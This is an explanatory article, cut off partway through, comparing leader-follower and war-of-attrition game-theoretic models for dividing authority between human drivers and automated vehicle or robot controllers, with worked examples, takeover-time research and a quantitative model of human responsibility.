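# Who should act when a human and an automated system share control: war-of-attrition and leader-follower models compared

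## When a human and an automated system disagree about who acts

In shared control, a person and an automated system can both act on the same machine, such as a car or a remotely driven robot. Their choices usually coincide, and then it hardly matters whose choice counts. Engineers have two main kinds of model for settling the matter when the choices differ. In a leader-follower model, one side decides first or has the final say, and the other adjusts to that decision. In a war of attrition, the two sides have equal standing, delay leaves both worse off, and the dispute ends when one side concedes.

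In an example from *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe (Rothfuß, 2022), a car's automation has better information about distant traffic because it receives messages from other cars, while the driver has better information about nearby traffic. An invented case shows how the two can disagree. A self-driving car with a person at the wheel is eight seconds from a junction. The automation selects a left turn because another car has reported a queue on the road ahead, which will cause a three-minute delay. The driver wants to go straight on because a lorry that the sensors have missed is unloading across the road to the left, which will cause a six-minute delay. Each has correct information about the road to avoid, but there is no time to explain it to the other.

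### Authority, ability and control

Authority is the right to have one's choice take effect, which is different from the ability to do the task. A sleeping driver may still have full authority, and a car may be able to make a turn without having the right to make it. Rothfuß treats authority as a ranking of actions, in which the lower-ranked side's action takes effect only when the higher-ranked side has broken down or has already reached its goal. The law usually ranks the person higher. Electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car whatever the driver is doing, is one of the few exceptions.

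*Meaningful human control* (2021) adopts a design rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues that authority should not exceed ability, and responsibility should not exceed authority. Giving a person the final decision therefore achieves little if that person is in no condition to make it.

The remaining terms describe what happens over time. Whoever starts an action or a change of control has the initiative. The level of automation is how independently the system is acting at a given moment, from manual control to full autonomy. A handover is a transfer of control between the human and the system, and an override is when one takes control without the other's agreement.

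The rules for transferring control can differ depending on the direction of the transfer. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a human who gives up control only by mutual agreement but can take it by overriding the automation. When the automation starts to do badly, an alert operator steps in early, while a tired or trusting one waits.

### Three separate questions

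"Who should act?" runs together three questions, and the junction raises all of them.

The first is which action to choose, turning left or going straight on. Rothfuß places this choice on what he calls the decision level, above the trajectory level (the exact path and speed) and the action level (the wheel and pedals). The driver could make it on a touchscreen and leave all the steering to the automation.

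The question of who is in control can arise even when the human and the system agree about what to do. For example, a car can hand over to its driver on an empty, straight road where no turn is in dispute. With remotely driven robots, the disagreement is often only about who is in control. *Negotiating Control* (2024) describes a system in which the operator and robot negotiate the level of automation.

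Then there is the question of how to combine two inputs that arrive at the same moment. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

$$u_s = \lambda u_h + (1-\lambda)u_c$$

Here $u_h$ is the human's input, $u_c$ is the automation's input, $u_s$ is the input the vehicle receives, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The human has full control at $\lambda = 1$, and the automation has full control at $\lambda = 0$. The weight can stay fixed or change as the vehicle moves.

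Blending works well when the human and the automation aim for nearly the same path, as in lane keeping. It works badly at the junction, where someone has to choose the road before the commands are blended. Suppose the driver holds the wheel at 0 degrees, the automation commands 90 degrees to the left, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The blended command is 45 degrees, which points the car at the corner between the two roads. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.8 gives 18 degrees, which doesn't follow either road. Rothfuß rejects the standard game models of joint steering for the same reason, since their solution methods assume that the two desired paths do not conflict.

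*Flip Co-op* (2025) makes a similar distinction between blending commands and switching authority from one side to the other. Much of the literature uses "shared control" for the first and "traded control" for the second.

### Four arrangements of authority

Most existing systems put the human in the lead. The car may recommend the left turn on a display, but the driver's choice takes effect. According to Rothfuß, designers like this arrangement because the automation doesn't have to account for how people make decisions, liability stays with the person, and the system never surprises the driver with an unwelcome manoeuvre. However, the driver can overrule a well-founded objection from the system without learning what it was.

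When the automation leads, the driver's information is lost instead. The car turns left and stops behind the lorry that the driver had seen. Few designers choose this arrangement for a task as broad as picking a route.

In a third group of designs, authority shifts. A car might monitor its driver, take over the choice of manoeuvre when the driver looks distracted, and give it back afterwards. Some robots that help a person move an object push harder while their force lines up with the person's and ease off when it does not. Rothfuß reports that joint performance improved in experiments with such robots, though participants found the changes of force hard to follow. Shifting authority also does little to help at the junction, where the driver is attentive, because one party still leads at any given moment and the follower's information goes unused.

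The fourth arrangement gives both sides equal authority. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) calls this horizontal cooperation, in contrast to vertical cooperation, where the higher-level agent has authority and is responsible for the decisions. Each side can propose, hold out or concede. This is attractive because holding out can show how much a side stands to lose. If each side holds out longer when it has more at stake, the driver, who stands to lose six minutes, will tend to outlast the automation, which stands to lose three. The car will then take the quicker road, even though neither side knew both figures.

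Rothfuß attaches three conditions to equal authority: the machine has to work reliably, the two sides have to be about equally good at the decision, and the person has to remain able to switch the automation off. He also points out that if the two could share all their information and had the same goal, they would agree, and how authority was divided would not matter. The case for equal authority therefore depends on limited communication between driver and car, or on goals that differ. A display that showed "queue ahead, three minutes" in time for the driver to take it in would remove much of the problem at this junction.

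Two sides with equal authority may not agree before they reach the junction. If both still hold out after eight seconds, another rule has to decide, and that rule gives one side higher authority. Rothfuß accepts that strictly equal authority therefore exists only until the deadline, and he notes that the same holds between two people or two machines. His two models of equal authority favour opposite sides at a fixed deadline. In his adaptive negotiation model, a side lowers the value it insists on as the deadline approaches, so an automation built on it ultimately gives in to the human, whereas one built on his war-of-attrition model may never concede.

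### Why designers keep people involved

Full automation would remove the conflict by removing the driver. Engineers have pursued it for decades, but Rothfuß observes that it becomes more costly as the number of functions grows, and that people remain better at abstract thinking and recognising situations. Law and liability also favour a person who can answer for the outcome. The obvious compromise, in which the automation acts and the person watches, makes poor use of the person.

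Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and flight decks to explain why people struggle to take over from automated systems. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Attention fades much faster: after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep watching a display on which very little happens. A person who has not been controlling the process also does not know its current state. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this, and usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

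Later researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and say that the person loses situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, quoted in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), defines situation awareness as perceiving the things around one, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. Drivers lose it through poor vigilance, over-reliance on the automation, too little information about the system, and low mental engagement, and a second task such as reading worsens the loss. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), these drivers then respond more slowly and less effectively when they have to resume control.

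Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on cars that ask the driver to take over. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A good number of drivers take much longer than the average, so a system designed around it will give them too little time. For 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, they calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds, and they warn that results from simulators and real cars can differ substantially.

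Outcomes improve when the driver has somewhat more time than the takeover needs, but get worse when the request comes far too early, partly because drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. These takeover times somewhat understate how long a driver needs, since a first conscious input shows that someone has started to drive but is weak evidence that they have understood the traffic. At the junction, a driver who needs three seconds to take over has five left in which to disagree, while a slow driver may have none.

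Rothfuß hopes that people who keep taking part in decisions will stay involved enough to supervise the lower-level steering. That is plausible but far from certain, because choosing a turn every few minutes does little to maintain a driver's steering skill. Involvement can also add to people's work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

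### The game theory needed

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The decision-makers, here the driver and the automation, are called players. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For an automated system, the payoff is a score its designers programmed, and saying that the system "prefers" one outcome to another means only that the outcome has a higher score.

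Suppose each player scores its favoured road at 10 and subtracts a point for every minute of delay it knows about on the other road. Picking different roads forces an emergency stop, worth 0 to both. The driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Automation picks straight on | Automation picks left |
|---|---|---|
| Driver picks straight on | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Driver picks left | 0, 0 | 4, 10 |

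A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the driver picks straight on, the automation's best response is also straight on, which gives it 7 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both sides picking straight on is one equilibrium. Both picking left is another, because a driver who switched alone would get 0 instead of 4. In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise, and the result is an emergency stop about 54 percent of the time.

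So equilibrium rules out some outcomes but doesn't determine which road the car takes. A leader-follower model adds an order of moves. If the driver can commit first to going straight on, the driver gets 10, and this outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. A war of attrition adds time, and the result depends on each side's stake, which is how much it loses by conceding and taking its next-best option. The driver's stake is 6 and the automation's is 3.

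Neither side can see the other's payoffs, however, so each has to act on a belief about them, which in game theory means a set of probabilities. Say the automation assigns a probability of 0.7 to a driver with a large stake, who will insist on going straight, and 0.3 to a driver with a small stake, who will accept the left turn. Choosing straight then yields 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 on average and choosing left yields 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the automation should give way. If it instead believes the two types of driver are equally likely, the averages are 3.5 and 5, and it should insist on turning left.

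All this assumes that players reason without limit about each other's reasoning. The experiments that Rothfuß cites suggest that people take only one or two steps of "they will expect me to", and three at most, so an equilibrium at best approximates what a driver will do.

### Measures for comparing the models

A rule for settling such conflicts can be judged by whose information it uses, how much time it loses, and whether it always produces a decision. A rule that always follows the driver ignores the system's report of a traffic queue, however good the report is. Disagreeing can waste seconds, while taking the wrong road can waste minutes. Giving the driver and the system equal authority risks losing time to disagreement in order to avoid the wrong road. A rule that usually finds the better road but sometimes fails to decide before the junction could be worse than a crude rule that always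 decides in time.

Safety must be measured separately, for example by collisions or the quality of driving after a handover, because a short journey can still be dangerous. Acceptance is whether people like the system and would keep using it, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. *Negotiating Control* notes that operators who misunderstand how a robot works may trust it too much or refuse to use it. Researchers commonly assess workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate how demanding a task was. Its scores need careful interpretation, since a driver who has stopped paying attention may also report a light load.

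## Leader-follower models of a single choice

Naming one side as leader guarantees a decision before the junction, which is the main attraction of leader-follower models. But game theorists and engineers mean different things by "leader", and results about the game theorists' leader apply to the engineers' leader only in some cases.

### Committing first and having the last word

In a Stackelberg game, the leader works out how the follower will respond, then commits to an action before the follower moves. In most work on shared control, the leader is whoever makes the final decision. The follower may propose an action, but the machine carries out the leader's choice.

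The two meanings can even apply to opposite sides. Suppose a car's display proposes a left turn and waits for the driver's answer. The automation has moved first, and the driver has the last word. If the driver can answer "no, straight on" and the car obeys, the proposal is only advice. If the driver can only accept or refuse, and refusing means stopping at the junction, the automation has a Stackelberg leader's advantage, because the driver will accept any turn they prefer to stopping.

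Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, define the equilibrium for two automated cars at a crossing. They write it in costs, which each car minimises. Written in payoffs, with $a_L$ and $a_F$ for the actions of leader and follower and $\pi_L$ and $\pi_F$ for their payoffs, the follower's best responses to a leader's action are

$$BR(a_L) = \arg\max_{a_F} \pi_F(a_L, a_F)$$

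If $r(a_L)$ is the best response that the follower actually picks, the leader chooses

$$a_L^* = \arg\max_{a_L} \pi_L\big(a_L, r(a_L)\big)$$

The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's action $a_L^*$ together with the follower's reply $r(a_L^*)$. When several replies are equally good for the follower, the definition needs a tie-break. Kataria and colleagues use the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower picks whichever of those replies is best for the leader. This is optimistic for a human follower, who may not know or care which reply is best for the leader.

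### What a fixed order gains

Suppose the human and the automation have to agree on manoeuvre A or manoeuvre B. The human prefers A, the automation's score is higher for B, and disagreement is worth nothing to either. The human's payoff comes first:

| | Automation picks A | Automation picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Human picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the human commits to A, the automation's best response is A, since 1 is better than 0. If the human commits to B, the automation's best response is B. The human therefore gets 3 by committing to A and 1 by committing to B, so the human chooses A. When the automation leads, it commits to B for the same reason. Either way, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1.

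If neither side moves first, there are three Nash equilibria, as in the earlier junction game: two in which the sides agree and one in which both randomise. In the last, the human picks A with a probability $p$ that leaves the automation indifferent between its two actions, so $p \times 1 = (1-p) \times 3$ and $p = 3/4$. By the same calculation, the automation picks A with probability 1/4. They agree on A 3/16 of the time, agree on B 3/16 of the time, and disagree the remaining 10/16 of the time. Each side's average payoff is 3/16 × 3 + 3/16 × 1 = 0.75.

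So the follower, who gets 1, does better than a player of equal standing who randomises. This doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the payoffs are symmetric, as here, and each side gets $a$ from its preferred agreement and $b$ from the other, randomising gives each side $ab/(a+b)$, which is always less than $b$.

The comparison does make leadership look better than it is, because randomising is the worst of the three equilibria. Each side would average 2 if both followed the same coin toss or took turns leading. The follower does better than under randomising because there is an order that both sides know.

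Kataria and colleagues found much the same when they simulated their two cars. Each car's controller weighed speed, effort and the risk of collision over the next 1.5 seconds. When both cars started from rest and ran the Nash controller, both yielded, so they avoided a crash but never settled which should go first. Giving one car a higher starting speed or naming one the leader produced an order. However, a stationary leader could still yield to a follower approaching at 0.3 metres per second, because the predicted penalty for a collision could outweigh its role as leader. No person took part, so the simulation shows how the two equilibria behave but gives no evidence about drivers.

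A fixed order also fails if the two sides disagree about who leads. In the game above, if the human commits to A and the automation commits to B, both get 0, which is worse than randomising. Kataria and colleagues simulated two cars that were both set up as leaders, and one of them yielded. A designer could not count on that, because the assigned roles did not require either car to yield.

### What a fixed order loses

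The game assumed that both sides know what each option is worth. In the following example, each side has only part of that knowledge. At a crossroads, the driver can see only the next street in each direction. The automation receives reports about the roads beyond, but its sensors misread a one-minute delay on the left street as three and a half minutes. The figures are invented, but the division of knowledge resembles the one that Rothfuß built into a driving simulator.

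| Delay in minutes | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next street (the driver sees this) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Roads beyond (the automation knows this) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| True total | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Total as the automation calculates it | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

The best road is to the left. A driver with the final say goes straight and loses three minutes compared with that road, while an automated system with the final say turns right and loses two. Neither would choose left, so changing the leader does not get the car onto the best road.

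Left is the second choice on both lists, so a procedure that lets each side make a second offer might reach it. That is partly luck, because with slightly different figures left could come last on both lists. The two sides could not then find it by bargaining over directions and would have to exchange the delays themselves.

The driver and the automation would not have to exchange much information. If the display showed only the delays on the roads beyond, 2, 6 and 2, the driver could add the delays visible through the windscreen and arrive at 3, 6 and 5. Showing the automation's totals would be less useful, because the driver could not know that the 5.5 included a misread street. Showing only "turn right" would leave the driver to choose between two wrong answers. The loss under a human leader depends heavily on what the follower can tell the leader and whether the leader has time to use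 it.

### Who has the last word today

A human driver can lead the automation in several ways. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, the driver decides how to divide the task. Wang and colleagues describe drivers who hand over the speed and keep the steering. In "conduct-by-wire" cars, an experimental design that Rothfuß reviews, the driver selects a manoeuvre on a touchscreen and the car carries it out. The screen marks the automation's preferred manoeuvre, but the driver can pick another.

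Some systems influence the human more strongly but still leave the final choice to them. Rothfuß describes an assistant by Della Penna and colleagues that makes the steering wheel less stiff when an obstacle appears, to encourage the driver to swerve sooner. The driver can compensate for the change. In their experiment, drivers crashed less and responded faster. A switching system for mobile robots by Owan and colleagues goes further, resisting the operator for a fixed time before it yields.

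The automation makes the final decision mainly where a person would be too slow. Like electronic stability control, automatic emergency braking can override a driver in an emergency that is beyond human response. Baltzer and colleagues, whose work Rothfuß also reviews, designed a car that first warns its driver in an emergency and eventually disconnects the driver's controls to bring itself to a safe state. The automation also makes the final choice of direction in one robot that people steer through a brain-computer interface, because the interface is slow and the operator's commands might arrive too late to avoid an obstacle.

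Besides being convenient for the designer, human leadership has legal and ethical justifications. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the legal regimes it compares all rely on human oversight as a safeguard. For example, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation provides for human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The ethical reason is that someone should be answerable for what the system does. The "tracing" condition for meaningful control requires that a system's actions be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The same work describes a failure to meet this condition at a ration shop using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, where the system denied people food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

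The demand for human involvement is most pressing for weapons. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, cite a US policy that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a British policy that no offensive system should attack a target without involving a human. Both policies require a person to take part, but that person may not affect what happens. Douer and Meyer built a model to determine whether the person does.

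### How much influence the last word carries

Imagine an observer who sees every recommendation the automation makes and tries to predict what the whole system will do. If the observer is always right, the human has added nothing, whatever the formal division of authority. Douer and Meyer turn this idea into a number with Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

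An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain action has an entropy of 0. If $Z$ is the action taken and $Y$ is the automation's recommendation, the human's share of causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the recommendation determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

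Suppose a car recommends going left on half of its trips and straight ahead on the other half, and the driver follows each recommendation 95 percent of the time. Then $H(Z)$ is 1 bit and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is about 0.29 bits, so the driver's share is 29 percent. Even though the driver always makes the final choice, the share falls to 8 percent for a driver who complies 99 percent of the time and rises to 72 percent for one who complies 80 percent of the time.

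Douer and Meyer worked out the shares for a weapon whose automation classifies objects as targets or harmless lookalikes. The operator can always overrule the automation. The two observe different properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and the operator also sees the automation's classification. Each has a sensitivity, $d'$, which is the distance between the average readings for targets and for harmless objects, in standard deviations. With a cutoff halfway between the averages, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 classifies 69 percent of objects correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2 classifies 84 percent correctly.

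The operator's share depends mostly on the ratio of the operator's sensitivity to the automation's. The share is below 20 percent when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the operator is at least three times as sensitive as the automation, the share is close to 100 percent. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to depart from their own judgement.

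These figures assume that the operator and the designers value the outcomes in the same way. If they don't, the operator has reason to distrust even an accurate recommendation. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if their evidence thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. In shared control, a human whose goals differ from those the designers programmed will therefore use their final say much more than one who is only less sensitive than the automation.

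The share measures a person's influence, not the quality of their judgement. A driver who ignored the car and tossed a coin would score 1, while a driver who checked every recommendation carefully and found it correct would score 0. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes, so one veto in a hundred trips barely changes the share, even if it prevents a fatal crash. A low share therefore shows that having the last word seldom changes the outcome. That is a good reason to doubt that the person is in control, but it does little to justify removing them.

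The calculations also assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the automation is. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer report that the model predicted what people actually did with a simple decision aid in two laboratory experiments. Even so, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later application of the model, describes itself as a proof of concept and an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

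A more serious gap for driving is that the model leaves out time. Douer and Meyer compare an operator "in the loop", who must approve each action, with one "on the loop", who can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. They find that the two can have equal responsibility, because the same information flows in both cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates the two by what happens if the person does nothing. A person on the loop is outside a process that produces a decision by default, and merely watching does not change the result. This distinction hardly matters for a driver who always answers within eight seconds, but it determines whether the car turns if the driver needs ten.

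### Objections to human leadership, and replies

A human leader can ignore a sound warning, just as an automated leader ignores what only the driver can see. Rothfuß adds that the human may have too little information to decide well, or too much to take in. Sending the driver the few missing figures, as in the crossroads example, is less drastic than taking away the driver's final decision. But this doesn't work when the warning is based on dozens of sensor readings that no one could absorb in time.

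Making warnings more forceful has a drawback, because people also give in to machines too readily. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that decision aids can produce over-reliance and complacency even when a person keeps formal authority. A louder warning makes drivers more likely to obey the system's objections, whether those objections are right or wrong. Some designers try to avoid this trade-off by making people think before they accept a recommendation, for instance by asking for their own answer first. That takes time, which a driver approaching a junction may not have.

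When people must approve every decision, they start approving without checking as the number of decisions grows. A more practical way to reduce this overload is to match the form of oversight to the stakes, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. A person would approve the most consequential actions one by one and only monitor the rest. In a car, the driver might choose the road while the automation chooses the lane. To monitor well, the person needs a signal that distinguishes harmful actions from merely unusual ones.

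Responsibility can be a reason for or against letting the human lead. If the person with the last word has little influence, keeping them in that role may only provide someone to blame. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who carries the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and its crash than people who had a choice. Organisations also have reasons to exaggerate the human role. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that exempted systems in which a human played a part, which encouraged companies to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did.

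Courts need not accept such claims. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, although the lender formally decides on the loan. *Don't blame me* recommends giving overseers enough information to understand the decision and a real chance to prevent harm, so that their final say would matter and holding them responsible would be fair.

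If a human leader has that much information and time, an investigator knows after a crash whose choice the car carried out. This is harder to establish when the driver and the automation have equal authority. If each had been holding out and one conceded two seconds before the junction, the investigator would also need a record of who gave way, when, and what each knew at the time.

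## Leader-follower models of shared steering

A choice of road happens once, so either the driver or the automation can make it first. But when both can turn the front wheels, each changes its steering input many times a second, and every change alters the position from which the other has to steer. The leader therefore has to plan a whole sequence of steering inputs and predict how the follower will respond to it.

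How much information each side has about the other depends partly on the hardware. Wang and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect shared control. In direct shared control, both sides act on the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel the automation's push. In indirect shared control, a computer mixes the two inputs before they reach the front wheels, so the driver has to judge what the automation is doing largely from how the car moves.

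### One car and two costs

Engineers describe the car at each instant by its state, a short list of numbers such as its sideways position, its sideways speed and its heading. Let $x_k$ be the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the human's steering input and $v_k$ the automation's. The next state is

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B_h u_k + B_a v_k$$

Here $A$ describes how the car moves if nobody steers, and $B_h$ and $B_a$ describe how strongly each input turns it. Each side has its own target path and a cost that it tries to keep low. In the simplest form, the costs are

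$$J_h = \sum_k \left[ q_h (y_k - r^h_k)^2 + p_h u_k^2 \right], \qquad J_a = \sum_k \left[ q_a (y_k - r^a_k)^2 + p_a v_k^2 \right]$$

where $y_k$ is the car's sideways position and $r^h_k$ and $r^a_k$ are the positions the two sides are aiming for. The weights $q$ penalise distance from the target path, and the weights $p$ penalise steering effort. Squared costs are convenient because each side's best response is then a linear function of the other's input, which a computer can calculate very quickly. Game theorists call this a linear-quadratic game.

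The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are defined as they are for single choices, except that each side now picks a whole sequence of inputs. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader substitutes the follower's best response into its own cost function, then minimises that function.

### Why each side may prefer to follow

A single step is enough to show what leading does. Suppose the two inputs add up, positive numbers mean steering to the right, the human wants the car to move 1 unit to the right, and the automation's target is straight ahead. Path error and effort count equally:

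$$J_h = (u+v-1)^2 + u^2, \qquad J_a = (u+v)^2 + v^2$$

Setting the derivative of $J_h$ with respect to $u$ to zero gives the human's best response, $u = (1-v)/2$. The automation's best response is $v = -u/2$, so it cancels half of the human's input. Solving the two equations gives the Nash equilibrium, $u = 2/3$ and $v = -1/3$.

A human who leads knows that the automation will cancel half the input. The car will move only $u/2$, so the human minimises $(u/2-1)^2 + u^2$ and chooses $u = 0.4$. If the automation leads, the car will move $(1+v)/2$ once the human responds, so the automation minimises $((1+v)/2)^2 + v^2$ and sets $v = -0.2$.

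| | Human's input | Automation's input | Car moves | Human's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (Nash) | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| Human leads | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Automation leads | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Whichever side leads, both do better than in simultaneous play, where they waste effort cancelling each other's steering. The leader can reduce this waste by pushing less, because the follower responds by pushing back less. But the leader has to ease off first, and the follower gets most of the benefit. The human's cost is 0.72 when following and 0.80 when leading, and the automation's is 0.08 when following and 0.20 when leading. Each side therefore does better by following, whereas in the earlier choice between manoeuvres A and B, each did better by leading.

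If a leader-follower model doesn't name the leader in advance, the choice of leader can become a small war of attrition. Suppose the human and the automation both keep steering simultaneously until one commits to leading. Each step of delay leaves the human 0.089 worse off than leading would, but leaves the automation only 0.022 worse off. The automation also gains more from following, 0.12 against the human's 0.08, so the human has the stronger reason to give in and lead.

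These results depend on the cost functions. Suppose instead that the automation's goal is also to move the car 1 unit to the right, so that its cost is $(u+v-1)^2 + v^2$. In simultaneous play, each side steers 1/3 and has a cost of 0.222. A leader steers only 0.2 and leaves the follower to steer 0.4, so the leader's cost is 0.20 and the follower's is 0.32. Each side does better by leading than by following, and the follower does worse than in simultaneous play. A leader backs down first when the two sides steer against each other, but leaves more of the steering to the follower when they steer the same way. A designer can't tell which case applies without knowing what the driver is trying to do.

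### Drivers who plan around the automation

Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, modelled a car with active front steering, which adds its own steering angle to the driver's. When its sensors detect an imminent collision, the controller plans a path around the obstacle and steers along it. In their example, a pedestrian runs into the road in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The controller begins a lane change to the left while the driver swerves to the right. Na and Cole cite a driving-simulator experiment by Katzourakis and colleagues in which drivers did steer against an active steering system. Na and Cole's own study used only a simulated driver.

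Both the driver and the controller look two seconds ahead. When the driver leads, they first predict the car's path from its current state and both sets of inputs. They then replace the controller's inputs with a formula for the controller's best response, and find the two-second sequence of steering angles that minimizes the driver's cost function. The car receives only the first angle, and the calculation starts again a hundredth of a second later. This method, called a receding horizon, makes the driver's commitment rather weak, because the controller responds to a two-second plan that the driver can revise almost at once.

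Na and Cole compared this model with three others. In one, each side ignores the other's steering. In another, the two play the Nash equilibrium. In the third, the cooperative model, each side minimises both path errors plus its own effort. When the driver and the controller gave the same weight to path errors, the car went straight down the middle in all three models, where the pedestrian was. With the driver as leader, the car ended up closer to the controller's path than to the driver's.

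Leading also takes the car away from where the leader wants to go in the one-step game. If the human aims for 1 unit to the right and the automation for 1 unit to the left, their inputs at the Nash equilibrium are 1 and −1, and the car goes straight. When the human leads, the human steers 0.6, the automation responds with −0.8, and the car moves 0.2 to the left. The human's cost still falls, from 2 to 1.8, because the saving in effort outweighs the larger path error. Na and Cole point out that a leading driver has to care more about path errors than the controller does just to keep the car in the middle. To get the car onto the driver's own path, they had to add a penalty on accumulated error, which makes the driver steer harder the longer the car stays off that path.

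They also found that both sides steered more at the Nash equilibrium than when they ignored each other, because each added steering to cancel the other's, which led the other to add more. In the original one-step example, two sides that ignored each other would steer 0.5 and 0. The human's cost would be 0.50, much lower than the 0.889 at the Nash equilibrium, and the automation's would be 0.25, slightly higher than 0.222. Taking the other side into account can therefore raise the combined cost of a conflict.

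Cooperation avoids most of this. In the one-step example, the cooperative model has both sides steer 0.2 to the right, at a cost of 0.40 to the human and 0.20 to the automation. In the simulation, Na and Cole plotted the cooperative steering angles on a scale up to 5 degrees, and the Nash and Stackelberg angles on scales up to 150 degrees. But each side has to know the other's target path and give it weight. Na and Cole suggest that the driver could learn where the controller is heading through forces on the steering wheel. With equal weights, cooperation still drives the car at the pedestrian with less effort, much as blending the two commands at the junction pointed the car at the corner.

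The leading driver in the model must also know how the car handles, where the controller is heading and how its steering algorithm works, which is a lot to expect of a person. Na and Cole say that full knowledge of the car's handling generally applies to expert drivers and may apply to ordinary drivers with extensive training on a particular car. It is harder to believe that anyone would calculate the controller's best response in the two seconds before a collision. An experienced driver might still learn from practice that the controller pushes back less when they steer more gently, and so behave similarly without the calculation.

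In a later simulation study, *Application of Open-Loop Stackelberg Equilibrium to Modeling a Driver's Interaction*, Na and Cole derived the leading driver's strategy by two mathematical methods. "Open-loop" means that each side plans from the initial state, without counting on later observations. Both methods gave the same steering rules, but one needed far less computing time. Na and Cole also modified the strategies for use in a future experiment.

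Na and Cole then ran experiments with human drivers. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* considers both Nash and Stackelberg strategies as descriptions of how a driver responds to automated steering. The driver model in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* uses only the Nash equilibrium, and they estimated its main parameters from data. A model fitted this way can reproduce a driver's steering even if the driver reasons quite differently, because the fitted weights can compensate for part of the difference. A good fit for the Nash model would also not be evidence that drivers act as leaders.

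*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) cites a study of simultaneous play by Braun and colleagues, in which two people who interacted through touch settled at a Nash equilibrium. This supports using game theory for shared steering, though two people may read each other's movements better than a driver can read a controller's.

The driver's lead is much easier to accept when the automation adopts the driver's goal. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes an earlier lane-change design in which the driver leads and the automation follows the driver's intended path. This reduces the driver's steering effort. The automation doesn't pull towards a path of its own, so the conflict in Na and Cole's example doesn't arise, but the design also gives no protection if the driver chooses the wrong path.

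### An automation that plans around the driver

A computer can do the leader's calculation more easily than a person can. Zhao and Zhu (2024) therefore make the automation the leader in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*. The automation plans at every step, while the driver decides at only two steps out of five. At the other three, the automation controls the car alone.

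The driver in this model usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one. If $g_i$ is the value of action $i$ to the driver, given the automation's plan, the driver chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda g_j)}$$

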